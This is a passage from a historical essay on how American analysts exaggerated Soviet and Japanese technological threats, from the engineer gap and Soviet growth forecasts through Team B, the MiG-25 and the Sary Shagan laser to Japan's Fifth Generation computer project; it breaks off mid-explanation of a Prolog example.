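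After the launch, physicists began using the figure. On 15 October 1957 Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate, urged Eisenhower, whom he knew from Columbia University, to use Sputnik as a reason to expand scientific training. Notes of the meeting, released much later, show that at least some of the scientists involved did not think the gap in numbers was real. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, wrote to colleagues about an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, cited the ratio in radio addresses. He pencilled questions in the margins of his typescript about where the ratio came from and how it had been computed, but he never took it out.

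Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, less than a year after Sputnik. It provided about $1 billion for science, mathematics, engineering and the study of foreign regions. Apart from benefits for veterans, the federal government had mostly stayed out of education since it gave land to found colleges in 1862. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or about 1,750 a year, when American universities were awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. It also supported half a million undergraduates. The historian Barbara Clowse, whom Kaiser quotes, studied how the law passed and concluded that its supporters were "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy".

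Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble, in which excitement about an asset raises its price and the higher price creates more excitement. The number of new physics doctorates rose until 1971, then fell 47 percent by 1980. In 1971 the American Institute of Physics ran a placement service where 1,053 physicists competed for 53 jobs. The fall followed cuts to defence and education budgets, the end of draft deferments for students, and a Pentagon audit that questioned the value of paying for basic research. The bad statistics did not cause the fall, but they had helped to expand the field well beyond what it could sustain after the cuts. In Britain, where people had also read about Sputnik, physics doctorates grew no faster than doctorates in general over the following decade.

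People could have known at the time that the engineer gap was exaggerated, because DeWitt's warnings were available in libraries, whereas the true number of Soviet missiles was secret. A physicist who lobbied for his profession was doing his job, as Kaiser says, and the money did pay for a lot of education. The officials who quoted the ratio to Congress without DeWitt's warnings had less excuse, especially those from the CIA, which was helping to fund the research. Still, even a rough tie was a remarkable achievement for a country with less than half of America's output, and DeWitt had good reason to tell Americans they had underrated Soviet science.

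### The same mistake in 2005

In October 2005 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* that the country was losing its advantage in science and technology. According to the report, China had graduated about 600,000 engineers the previous year and India 350,000, compared with about 70,000 in the United States. Newspapers and members of Congress repeated the comparison.

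A team at Duke University led by Gary Gereffi and Vivek Wadhwa tried to find out where the numbers came from, and published a recount that December. The Chinese total included people who had finished courses of two or three years, and Chinese provinces had no common definition of an engineer. The American total covered only four-year degrees and left out most of computer science and information technology. Duke counted the same subjects in all three countries:

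| Graduates in engineering, computer science and information technology, 2004 | China | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year degrees | about 352,000 | about 137,000 | about 112,000 |
| Including shorter courses | about 644,000 | about 222,000 | about 215,000 |

The recount cut China's lead in four-year engineering degrees from more than eight to one to about two and a half to one, and the United States awarded more per person. Even the lower Chinese figure may have been too high, since the team had to rely on official totals. As in the 1950s, the larger number had come from treating short or part-time training as equivalent to an American degree. China still produced far more engineers than the United States, and its numbers were rising quickly.

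In the 2014 book *Falling Behind?*, the demographer Michael Teitelbaum identifies five cycles of alarm, boom and bust in the American scientific workforce since the Second World War. An interested group, such as employers, universities or a government agency, warns of a shortage. Congress responds with money or visas, and students enter the field. Because a doctorate takes years, many of them finish after the money has run out. Teitelbaum found little evidence of the general shortages claimed, although particular fields sometimes did run short. Even when a false comparison with a rival leads to useful spending, it can harm the people it draws into a field, who may find no jobs when they finish training.

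### When Soviet output would overtake America's

The second claim concerned the size of the Soviet economy. Allen Dulles (1959), the head of the CIA, gave the official estimates to a subcommittee of Congress on 13 November 1959 in *Statement by Allen W. Dulles*. He put Soviet gross national product (GNP), the total output of the economy, at about 45 percent of America's and said it had grown by about 7 percent a year since 1950. He estimated that industrial output had grown by roughly 10 percent a year, at least twice as fast as in the United States. *Time* reported the 7 percent figure alongside an American rate of about 3 percent.

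Most of the statement was more balanced than those figures suggest. Dulles said that nearly half of Soviet workers were on farms, compared with about a tenth of American workers, yet American farmers grew a third more. Soviet industry needed 20 percent more labour than American industry to produce about 40 percent as much. He expected Soviet farm output to rise by 18 to 20 percent under the Seven Year Plan, although the plan called for 55 to 60 percent.

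He was more impressed by the plan's target for industry, which was to raise output by 80 percent between 1958 and 1965, or 8.8 percent a year. He thought this was mostly achievable. If American industry grew by 4 percent a year, meeting the target in full would have brought Soviet industrial output to about 55 percent of the American level by 1965.

Economists disagreed about how fast the Soviet economy had been growing, partly because they measured different periods. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American institute, found that Soviet industry had grown by only 3.9 percent a year between 1913 and 1955. Dulles objected that this period included the revolution and a civil war, and that output in 1928 was no higher than in 1913. His objection was fair as a description of the past, but the decade after 1950 was also an unusual basis for a forecast, because a country can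 grow more easily while it is recovering from a war and can copy Western machines. Dulles noted that Soviet industry had been built on technology from the West.

A forecast of the date when one economy will overtake another needs only three numbers: the current ratio of the smaller economy to the larger one (R), the growth rate of the smaller (s) and the growth rate of the larger (a). If the growth rates stay constant, the number of years is

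T = ln(1/R) ÷ ln((1 + s)/(1 + a))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from Dulles's ratio of 45 percent in 1959, the results are as follows:

| Soviet growth per year | Years to overtake if America grows 3% a year | Years to overtake if America grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 14 | 17 |
| 7% | 21 | 28 |
| 6% | 28 | 42 |
| 5% | 42 | 83 |
| 4% | 83 | never |

If the Soviet economy grows 7 percent a year and the American economy 3 percent, the Soviet Union overtakes the United States in 1980. Lowering Soviet growth by one percentage point delays that by seven years, a second point by another 14, and a third by another 41. The date depends on the difference between the two rates, so when that difference is small, a minor error in either rate moves the date a great deal. Western estimates of Soviet growth in the 1950s ranged from 6 to 9 percent, so economists who agreed about everything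 else could have put the date anywhere from 1973 to 1987. They also could not know whether the growth would continue.

The starting ratio was also uncertain. Greenslade's *Rubles Versus Dollars*, a paper from the CIA's files, discusses the economist Morris Bornstein's calculations for 1955. They put Soviet output at 53 percent of American output when both countries' goods were valued in dollars, 27 percent when valued in roubles, and 38 percent on an average of the two. Such differences are normal because each country tends to make more of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger at the other country's prices. But with Soviet growth of 7 percent a year and American growth of 3 percent, the three ratios give overtaking dates of about 1972, 1989 and 1980. A contemporary critic of Dulles, whose article the CIA also kept, pointed out that such forecasts depended on the current ratio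 and the assumed growth rates, and complained that it was unclear which year Dulles's industrial ratio referred to.

Millions of students read the forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one in Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook. The 1961 edition had a graph running from 1960 to 2000. According to Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), it showed American output starting at twice the Soviet level and growing more slowly. Samuelson's assumptions gave overtaking dates of 1984 and 1997. To catch up from half the American level, the Soviet economy had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster for the 1984 date and about 1.9 points faster for the 1997 date, so a difference of one percentage point in annual growth moved the date by 13 years.

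The later editions are harder to defend. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the dates had moved to between 2002 and 2012 in the 1980 edition. (Joffe gives the earlier date as 2010.) If the 1961 forecast had been right, Soviet output in 1980 would have been between 73 and 89 percent of American output. Yet Levy and Peart's *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (2011) found that American textbooks kept the ratio constant from 1960 to 1980 while teaching that the Soviet economy was growing faster. These claims were inconsistent, because faster Soviet growth would have raised the ratio.

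The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart partly blame how the textbooks described an economy. Textbook writers assumed that both systems used their resources efficiently, and paid little attention to institutions, such as who gave the orders and what happened to a manager who missed a target. On that assumption, a country that invests more of its income will grow faster. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* quotes Levy and Peart's finding of "an asymmetric response to past forecast errors". Samuelson, for example, postponed the date of the overtaking after each failed forecast but did not drop the idea.

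Soviet growth slowed in the 1960s and again in the 1970s, and by the early 1980s it was no faster than America's. Much of the earlier growth came from moving people off farms and investing in heavy industry. This could not continue at the same pace, because a farm worker can move to a factory only once and each additional steel mill adds less than the one before. Dulles told Congress in 1959 that past growth had rested largely on investment in heavy industry, and he expected further investment to keep Soviet industry growing rapidly. His figures for the 1950s were well within the range of expert opinion, so on that evidence he did not inflate the threat. Samuelson's first forecast was also a reasonable guess, although he understated its uncertainty. He exaggerated when he kept repeating it for two decades despite contrary figures in his own book.

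### The cybernetics scare

A third fear was that the Soviet Union would use computers to solve the problem of running a planned economy. *Cybernetics*, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Its central idea is feedback, as in a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. A planned economy could use feedback on a huge scale, because planners must decide what every factory should make and then find out whether the factory made it.

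In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics as a "pseudo-science", the historian Slava Gerovitch writes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). After Stalin's death it became respectable and then fashionable. In October 1961 the Soviet Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party's new programme gave the subject a leading place. Soviet economists proposed a national network of regional computer centres that would collect economic data and help to work out the best plan.

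Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics alarmed Americans who read about it. One reviewer of the Academy's volume wondered whether cybernetics was among the weapons Khrushchev had in mind when he threatened to "bury" the West. The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. On 15 October 1962, its head, John Ford, was explaining the danger to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at Robert McNamara's house when he was interrupted by news that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba.

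Two days after his talk, Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, the historian who was a special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage". He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole groups of industries controlled by self-teaching computers, and that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

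In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to compare the two countries' work. Wiesner knew the field well and thought a "cybernetics gap" "ridiculous in the extreme". Kenneth Arrow, the panel's leading economist and later a Nobel laureate, had already given his opinion on 1 November, less than two weeks after Schlesinger's warning. He wrote that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were doing for themselves, and that nobody had worked out how to use the enormous amount of data the Soviets were collecting. Herbert Simon, another future Nobel laureate, remembered that the panel dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He added that a frightening report would have brought his own field, artificial intelligence, all the money it could use.

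The CIA's analysts continued to issue warnings after the panel stopped work at the end of 1963. In 1964 they reported that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the centre of a national economic information system, on a site already chosen in Moscow. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was responsible for developing the system, was working in a few crowded rooms without a computer, and its new building was not ready until the mid-1970s. A 1965 report suggested that regional computer centres would be connected by 1967. The institute did not receive its first computer until that year, and it had to install the slow, unreliable machine in a local high school. Its first "network" joined that machine to a better one in Leningrad. In 1966 the analysts listed 350 computer centres that might become part of the "nervous system" of the Soviet government. Most such centres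 had only one machine and no connection to any other, and the whole of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968.

Gerovitch thinks the analysts confused the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists with the policy of the Soviet government. The mistake was understandable in 1961, because the party programme had endorsed cybernetics and outsiders found it hard to see inside Soviet ministries. Arrow's letter shows that a sceptical reader could do better with the evidence available in 1962. By the mid-1960s the analysts had less excuse, since a national computer network needs a great many computers and the Soviet Union was very short of them. Schlesinger's "may" was fair for a guess about 1970, but he also presented as fact an "all-out" Soviet commitment in 1962 that did not exist.

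### What became of the Soviet network

Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed the most ambitious version of the project. Work on the system, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, began in 1962, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. Glushkov wanted a national network that would carry economic information between factories, regional centres and Moscow. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still have planned without market prices, but computer models would have helped it plan faster. Glushkov also considered replacing cash with electronic money.

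Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. New East Digital Archive reports that he had been promised the support of Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier. Neither attended the meeting. The finance ministry opposed the project, and the Politburo refused to pay for the national network. In 1971 the leadership endorsed only local systems for managing individual factories and ministries. Many of these could not exchange data with one another, although data exchange had been the purpose of the original plan.

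*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) follows the proposals through the party and government agencies that debated and revised them. Officials at every level had reason to obstruct a system that might take decisions away from them or reveal what their factories were really producing. The military had money and was building its own network, but when civilian economists asked to share it, the defence ministry replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The historian Benjamin Peters reaches a similar conclusion in *How Not to Network a Nation*. The MIT Press Bookstore's summary of the book says that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists", and attributes the Soviet failure to unregulated competition among self-interested institutions.

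American researchers had generous public funding and cooperated fairly well. From 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) put large sums into computing and artificial intelligence, and in 1969 it started the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The scare may have helped create a favourable mood, but J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the funding office, had been interested in interactive computing for years. The ARPANET was at first meant only to let research groups share their computers. The Soviet network failed because Soviet officials stopped it, not because of the American effort.

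### Why the Soviet Union looked stronger than it was

Ding told the Senate in 2023 that assessments based on innovation had overestimated Soviet science and technology after the war. He calls the underlying problem a *diffusion deficit*, meaning a strong capacity to innovate but a weak capacity to spread innovations. His testimony cites an estimate that even in rich countries, 93 percent of productivity growth came from knowledge that originated abroad.

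A diffusion deficit explains the exaggerated fears about Soviet engineers and computers quite well. Counts of Soviet graduates measured how many trained people entered the economy, but many of them ended up in desk jobs or had never used a laboratory. Soviet plans for cybernetics showed that researchers had ideas, but an institute with excellent mathematicians could not get a decent computer. Ding's argument explains less about the growth forecasts, because GNP measures output whatever its source. Those forecasts failed mainly because people assumed that a good decade of growth would continue. The Soviet Union did better in military technology, where it could concentrate its best people on a few projects.

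Dulles understood this concentration in 1959. He told Congress that American visitors were surprised that a country able to send a probe to the Moon did not bother to make its plumbing work. He thought Soviet leaders could have fixed the plumbing but chose not to. The history of the computer network suggests that he overestimated their abilities. Soviet leaders announced in 1961 that computers would help build communism, but ten years later they still could not get their own ministries to share them.

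## Soviet advanced weapons, 1976 to 1989

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned in 1959 about a Soviet first strike, accused the US intelligence agencies of underestimating Soviet missile forces year after year. He had a good case, because the agencies had repeatedly predicted too few missiles in the 1960s. His criticism led to an experiment in which outsiders reviewed the government's secret evidence. Over the next decade some of those outsiders, along with an Air Force general and the Pentagon, exaggerated the capabilities of Soviet weapons or described weapons that did not exist.

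### The outside panel of 1976

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures, shared Wohlstetter's concern. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to let outside experts analyse the CIA's data and see whether they reached the same conclusions. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976.

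Bush set up three outside panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Pipes (1986) later defended the exercise in *Team B*, where he recalled that the CIA gave his group the data its own analysts were using. The group had at most twelve weeks, and some of the data was so sensitive that members had to read it at the agency's headquarters.

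*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the Team B report now in the CIA's public files, states that the organisers deliberately chose members known to "take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the intelligence agencies did. The members concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking nuclear superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. They thought the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. In their view, the agencies had missed this through "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American strategists mostly held that neither side could win a nuclear war, so the agencies' analysts interpreted each new Soviet missile as a deterrent.

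Team B did not claim that the Soviet Union was already ahead, compare Soviet forces with American ones, or try to judge whether the Soviets would succeed. Much of the press coverage that followed a leak in December 1976 missed this. But Team B's report also included claims about particular weapons, which could be checked against later evidence.

### Weapons that nobody had found

One claim concerned American missile submarines, the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The usual way to find a submarine is to listen for it. The Soviets were behind in this, and since the mid-1960s they had spent heavily on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the earth's magnetic field. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies gave this work little chance of success within ten years.

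Team B thought this was far too confident. Its members wrote that, given how much the Soviets were spending, the absence of a finished system was "difficult to understand". They suggested that the Soviets might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more.

The trouble is that they treated a failure to find the system as a reason to think it existed. Suppose an analyst gives a secret system a probability *p* of existing, and thinks that a search would find it with probability *d* if it did exist. After the search finds nothing, the probability should be

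p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If *p* and *d* are both one half, the probability falls to one third. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, *d* is zero and the probability stays at one half. Heavy spending was a fair reason to start with a higher *p*, but an empty search could not raise the probability further. An ordinary explanation for the missing system was that the problem was very hard and the research had not solved it.

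The missile-gap estimators had refused to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the Soviet force was small, but Team B went further and treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet system to track American missile submarines as evidence for one. Its members had better grounds for saying that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, and that the Navy kept much of the relevant evidence to itself. Some Soviet submarines did carry sensors for following wakes, but no Soviet system that could reliably track American missile submarines across the open ocean has come to light.

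Team B's forecast for the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The Soviets had a little over 20 in service in 1976, so they would have had to build more than 60 a year. In 1984 they had about 235. They had told the United States during arms control talks in 1979 that they would build no more than 30 a year, which fits the 1984 number well. Total production reached about 500 only when it ended in 1993.

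Team B and the CIA also disagreed about what the Backfire was for. The CIA thought it was mainly for targets around the Soviet Union's borders, in Europe and China. A CIA study of twelve flights had put its unrefuelled radius at about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, well below the 2,800 miles that most of the other agencies accepted. Team B replied that this hardly mattered because the aircraft could refuel in the air. It admitted that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practised refuelling very little and had not moved Backfires to Arctic bases, but argued that they could soon have a tanker fleet and that the bomber's real purpose might become clear only when there were more Backfires. This argument made Team B's claim about Soviet intentions almost impossible to refute at the time.

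### The MiG-25

On 6 September 1976, twelve days after Team B first met, the Soviet pilot Lieutenant Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate, in northern Japan, and asked for asylum in the United States. The MiG-25 was one of the Soviet aircraft the West feared most.

The MiG-25 had alarmed American analysts for almost ten years. In 1967 a version that the Soviets called the Ye-266 flew a 500-kilometre circuit at about 2,980 kilometres an hour, nearly three times the speed of sound. Photographs showed huge engine intakes and large wings, which usually help a fighter turn tightly. Analysts assumed that the Soviets had kept the weight down with titanium, as the Americans had on their own fastest aircraft, and many concluded that the MiG-25 was fast, agile and capable of flying long distances. In 1973 the Secretary of the Air Force, Robert Seamans, called it probably the best interceptor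 in production anywhere. Fear of the MiG-25 strengthened the case for the F-15, a new American fighter.

American and Japanese specialists took Belenko's aircraft apart before Japan sent it back in crates. It was mostly steel, with titanium only in some of the hottest places. The aircraft was so heavy that it needed large wings, and it turned poorly. Its radar used vacuum tubes, which American designers had largely replaced with transistors, and had great trouble picking out low-flying aircraft against the ground. Belenko said the MiG-25 could fight only about 300 kilometres from its base with its engines at full power. Pilots were supposed to stay below 2.8 times the speed of sound, since going faster could ruin the engines.

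The speed records were genuine, but they were set by specially prepared aircraft and gave no evidence of how well a service aircraft could turn or how far it could fly. Analysts had inferred those qualities from what an American designer would have wanted from such speed. This was mirror-imaging, the same error Team B had found in the CIA's work, but this time it made the Soviet Union look stronger.

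The Soviets had built the MiG-25 to catch fast, high-flying bombers, and it suited that job. Steel was cheaper than titanium and easier to weld, and the radar's extreme power helped it overcome jamming. Belenko also told the Americans about an improved successor, which entered service in the early 1980s as the MiG-31, with a more advanced type of radar than any other fighter then carried. Before 1976 nobody in the West could examine the MiG-25 closely, so a cautious analyst might well have worried about it, but the evidence did not support calling it the best in the world.

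### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

A more exotic fear was that the Soviets were developing a weapon to destroy missiles in flight with a beam of atomic particles. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was the main promoter of this fear. He was also among the experts who briefed Team B, which concluded that Soviet work on lasers and particle beams for missile defence was "of a magnitude that it is difficult to overestimate".

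Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. On 2 May the trade journal *Aviation Week & Space Technology* reported that a site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, might be testing such a weapon. Its editorial claimed that the Soviets had made a breakthrough that might soon let them neutralise the entire American ballistic missile force. Pike (1992) reviewed the evidence in *The Death-Beam Gap* after American visitors toured the site in September 1992. The Soviets had been using the site to test nuclear rocket engines, which produce thrust by heating hydrogen in a reactor and expelling it.

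| What American intelligence saw | How believers in the beam weapon explained it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long, reportedly with concrete walls 10 feet thick | A hall for a particle accelerator | A hall for three test reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, in chambers cut into granite | Containers to capture energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
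| Railway tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for cooling and pumping the beam tubes | Rocket propellant |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments to track the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Waste energy from beam tests | Rocket exhaust |

The explanations all assumed that the site was for a beam weapon. Each was possible by itself, and their agreement made the whole story look strong, but a nuclear rocket explained the same five observations at least as well. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested this at the time. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket programme by then, and the Soviets scheduled tests for times when American satellites were not overhead.

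Officials doubted Keegan's explanation without having the right one. Within weeks, President Carter, his defence secretary Harold Brown and the CIA all denied that the Soviets had made such a breakthrough. So did Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency who had served on Team B. He said that one worst-case assumption might be right, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is". "Never" is too strong, but a theory that needs five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, has only about a 3 percent chance of being right.

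Keegan lost the argument inside the government, but Pike credits the uproar with helping to expand American research on beam weapons. Work on a large chemical laser called Alpha began in 1978, and contracts for a targeting system followed in 1979. These projects later became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to defend the country against missiles. The suspicion about Semipalatinsk had some basis, since the Soviets also used a reactor there for experiments on lasers, but Keegan had claimed far more than that.

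### The laser at Sary Shagan

In 1981 the Pentagon began publishing *Soviet Military Power*, a series of booklets for the general public, with paintings of weapons that no Western photographer had seen. One of the most alarming subjects was a laser at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test site in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon claimed the laser had "some capability to attack U.S. satellites", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. The intelligence agencies agreed, and the CIA's *Soviet Directed Energy Weapons* (1985) listed a ground-based laser that could already damage some American satellites.

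In July 1989 American scientists and members of Congress visited the site on a trip that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes two laser systems that shared one set of optics. The first combined 19 ruby lasers with an average power of 5 watts each, or 95 watts altogether. The second was a carbon dioxide laser that produced 20 kilowatts, of which only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the mirrors that aimed the beam. Designers of laser weapons were considering power levels in megawatts, or thousands of kilowatts.

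Soviet scientists supplied the power figures, which the visitors did not measure. But the visitors could see that the mirrors had no cooling and were exposed to the air in the building, which would make no sense for a powerful beam. The control equipment used punch cards and 1960s technology. The scientists at the site said they used the lasers to measure the distance to aircraft fitted with special reflectors and had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

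After analysts had watched a videotape of the visit, a Pentagon spokesman told the press that there was "no change in our estimate" of the site's capabilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The physicist James Benford later gave a better reason for doubt in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* (Benford, 2014), pointing out that the visit took place two years after it was first proposed, so the Soviets had time to remove whatever they wanted to hide.

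Benford also cited Polyus, an 80-ton spacecraft that the Soviets launched in May 1987, as a one-megawatt laser and the test of a battle station. The spacecraft was actually a test model without the laser, and it fell into the Pacific before reaching orbit, but it does show that the Soviets were seriously planning a laser weapon in space. At Sary Shagan, the visitors saw an unfinished underground hall, perhaps 70 metres long, that the Soviets had built around 1970 for a high-powered laser driven by explosions and had abandoned at an early stage. So the Pentagon was right that Sary Shagan had been part of a weapons programme, but nobody has shown that the laser there in the 1980s could do what the booklet claimed.

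Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the tour, guessed that SDI had "probably got an extra $10 billion because of this place", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*. No budget document links such a sum to the site.

### The Pentagon's own table

While one part of the Pentagon was publishing the booklets, its research office was sending Congress a yearly comparison of the two countries in the twenty basic technologies it considered most important. A version from 1986 survives in the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986):

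| Standing | Technologies |
|---|---|
| United States ahead (15) | Computers and software; signal processing; radar; electro-optical sensors; guidance and navigation; stealth; optics; microelectronics; telecommunications; submarine detection; propulsion; materials; robotics; life sciences; production |
| Equal (3) | Directed energy (lasers); mobile power sources; fluid dynamics |
| Soviet Union ahead (2) | Conventional warheads; nuclear warheads |

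The United States was ahead in submarine detection, where Team B had suspected a secret Soviet success, and the two sides were level in lasers. According to a covering note in the CIA file, the Soviets did not seem able to compete in space-based missile defence because they were too far behind in computers and sensors, and a weapon system takes "more than just directed energy and power sources".

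The table undermined any suggestion that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in technology itself, but it does not prove that the booklets were false. The table covered technology that was ready to use, whereas the booklets dealt mostly with weapons in the field, and the Soviets had far more tanks and artillery. A country can use older technology in large numbers and still be very dangerous. The table was public, so anyone who quoted the booklets to Congress could have checked it.

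The Pentagon responded partly by stressing the direction of change, using arrows in the table to mark fields where the gap was closing. In April 1988 it rated the United States equal or superior in 25 of 31 types of weapon but still warned that the American lead was in danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. The 1990 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, published the year before the Soviet Union broke up, included a chart that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted. It again showed the United States ahead in most deployed systems, with arrows marking change in the Soviet Union's favor in several of them.

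### The case for Team B

Some Soviet advances were real. According to a 1985 Fortune article, most Western analysts thought that Soviet nuclear missiles were about as powerful and accurate as American ones, and that neither side led in tanks or surface-to-air missiles. Team B had correctly predicted a large programme for the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any target in Europe, and the Soviets eventually deployed about 400 launchers. Team B also feared that the Soviets would secretly add a third stage to these missiles so that they could reach the United States, but there is no sign that this happened.

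The defence of Team B is strongest on Soviet aims. Pipes argued that Soviet military journals discussed how to win a nuclear war and ignored the American idea that both sides should remain vulnerable. The agencies had expected the Soviets to stop building missiles once they had as many as the United States, but they kept building. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets thought like Americans. That criticism was a good one, since Soviet officers did plan to fight with nuclear weapons if war came.

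But the political scientist Richard Betts has pointed out that Team B confused how Soviet officers planned to fight a war with whether Soviet leaders were willing to start one. There was much evidence that those leaders badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Team B also tended to assume that the Soviets would achieve their aims. Its members noted that the Soviet civil defence programme aimed to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million, and saw "no reason to believe" that the Soviets would fail to hold them to an acceptable level.

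The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) praised the two technical panels and accepted some of Team B's criticisms, but found that the choice of members for Pipes's panel had made the outcome "predetermined". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had doubted them. A similar panel in 1962, he said, would have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good reason to ask critics to make their case, but not to treat the result as a balanced judgment of the evidence. Pipes remembered officials telling him to make the case as strongly as he could.

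Team B was also right that the CIA had badly underestimated what the Soviet military cost. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 percent of Soviet output to 11–13 percent. Team B took this as proof that the military came first and that the civilian economy would not hold it back "in the foreseeable future". However, most of the increase came from higher estimates of what Soviet weapons cost to make, not from the discovery of a much larger force. Soviet arms factories were therefore less efficient than the agency had believed, and the military was a heavier burden on a slowing economy. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976.

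## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held an international conference on its plan to spend ten years developing a new kind of computer that could reason, translate and understand speech. This Fifth Generation project caused the first big public alarm in the United States over another country's work in AI. Japan had taken the lead in car production and overtaken the United States in memory chips, so many Americans expected Japan to take the lead in computers next.

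### What MITI set out to build

Engineers counted generations of computers by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with very large numbers of components. MITI wanted the fifth generation to differ in how it worked. The new computer would draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules, and it would have many processors working at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer carried out one instruction after another.

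MITI's advisers settled on this design between 1979 and 1981, after more than a hundred meetings. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, who recalls that earlier national projects had helped Japanese firms catch up with foreign ones. By 1979 Japanese computers were among the best in the world, and officials wanted to contribute something original, even at the risk of failure. MITI invited foreign institutes to take part and presented interim results at international conferences.

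In 1982 the Japanese government and computer companies set up a laboratory in Tokyo, called ICOT, under an engineer named Kazuhiro Fuchi. He began with about 40 researchers, all under 35, whom the companies lent him for three years at a time. Their goal was a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. Logic machines of the early 1980s could make about 10,000 per second, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme that followed.

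Fuchi also had practical targets for the 1990s, which Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) listed:

- a typewriter that took dictation from hundreds of different speakers, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words
- a scanner that could tell 100,000 images apart, enough to read Japanese characters
- a machine that translated Japanese into other major languages with 90 percent accuracy, leaving the rest to people

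### How a logic program reasons

ICOT based its work on logic programming, which researchers in Marseille and London had invented in the 1970s, and on its main language, Prolog. In most languages a programmer writes out the steps that the computer should take. In Prolog the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. Here is a complete program:

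```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Ann is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Cara. The last line is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks who Ann's grandchildren are. The computer works backwards from the question:

1. It matches the question to the rule, with Ann as X. It now needs a child of Ann, and then a child of that child.
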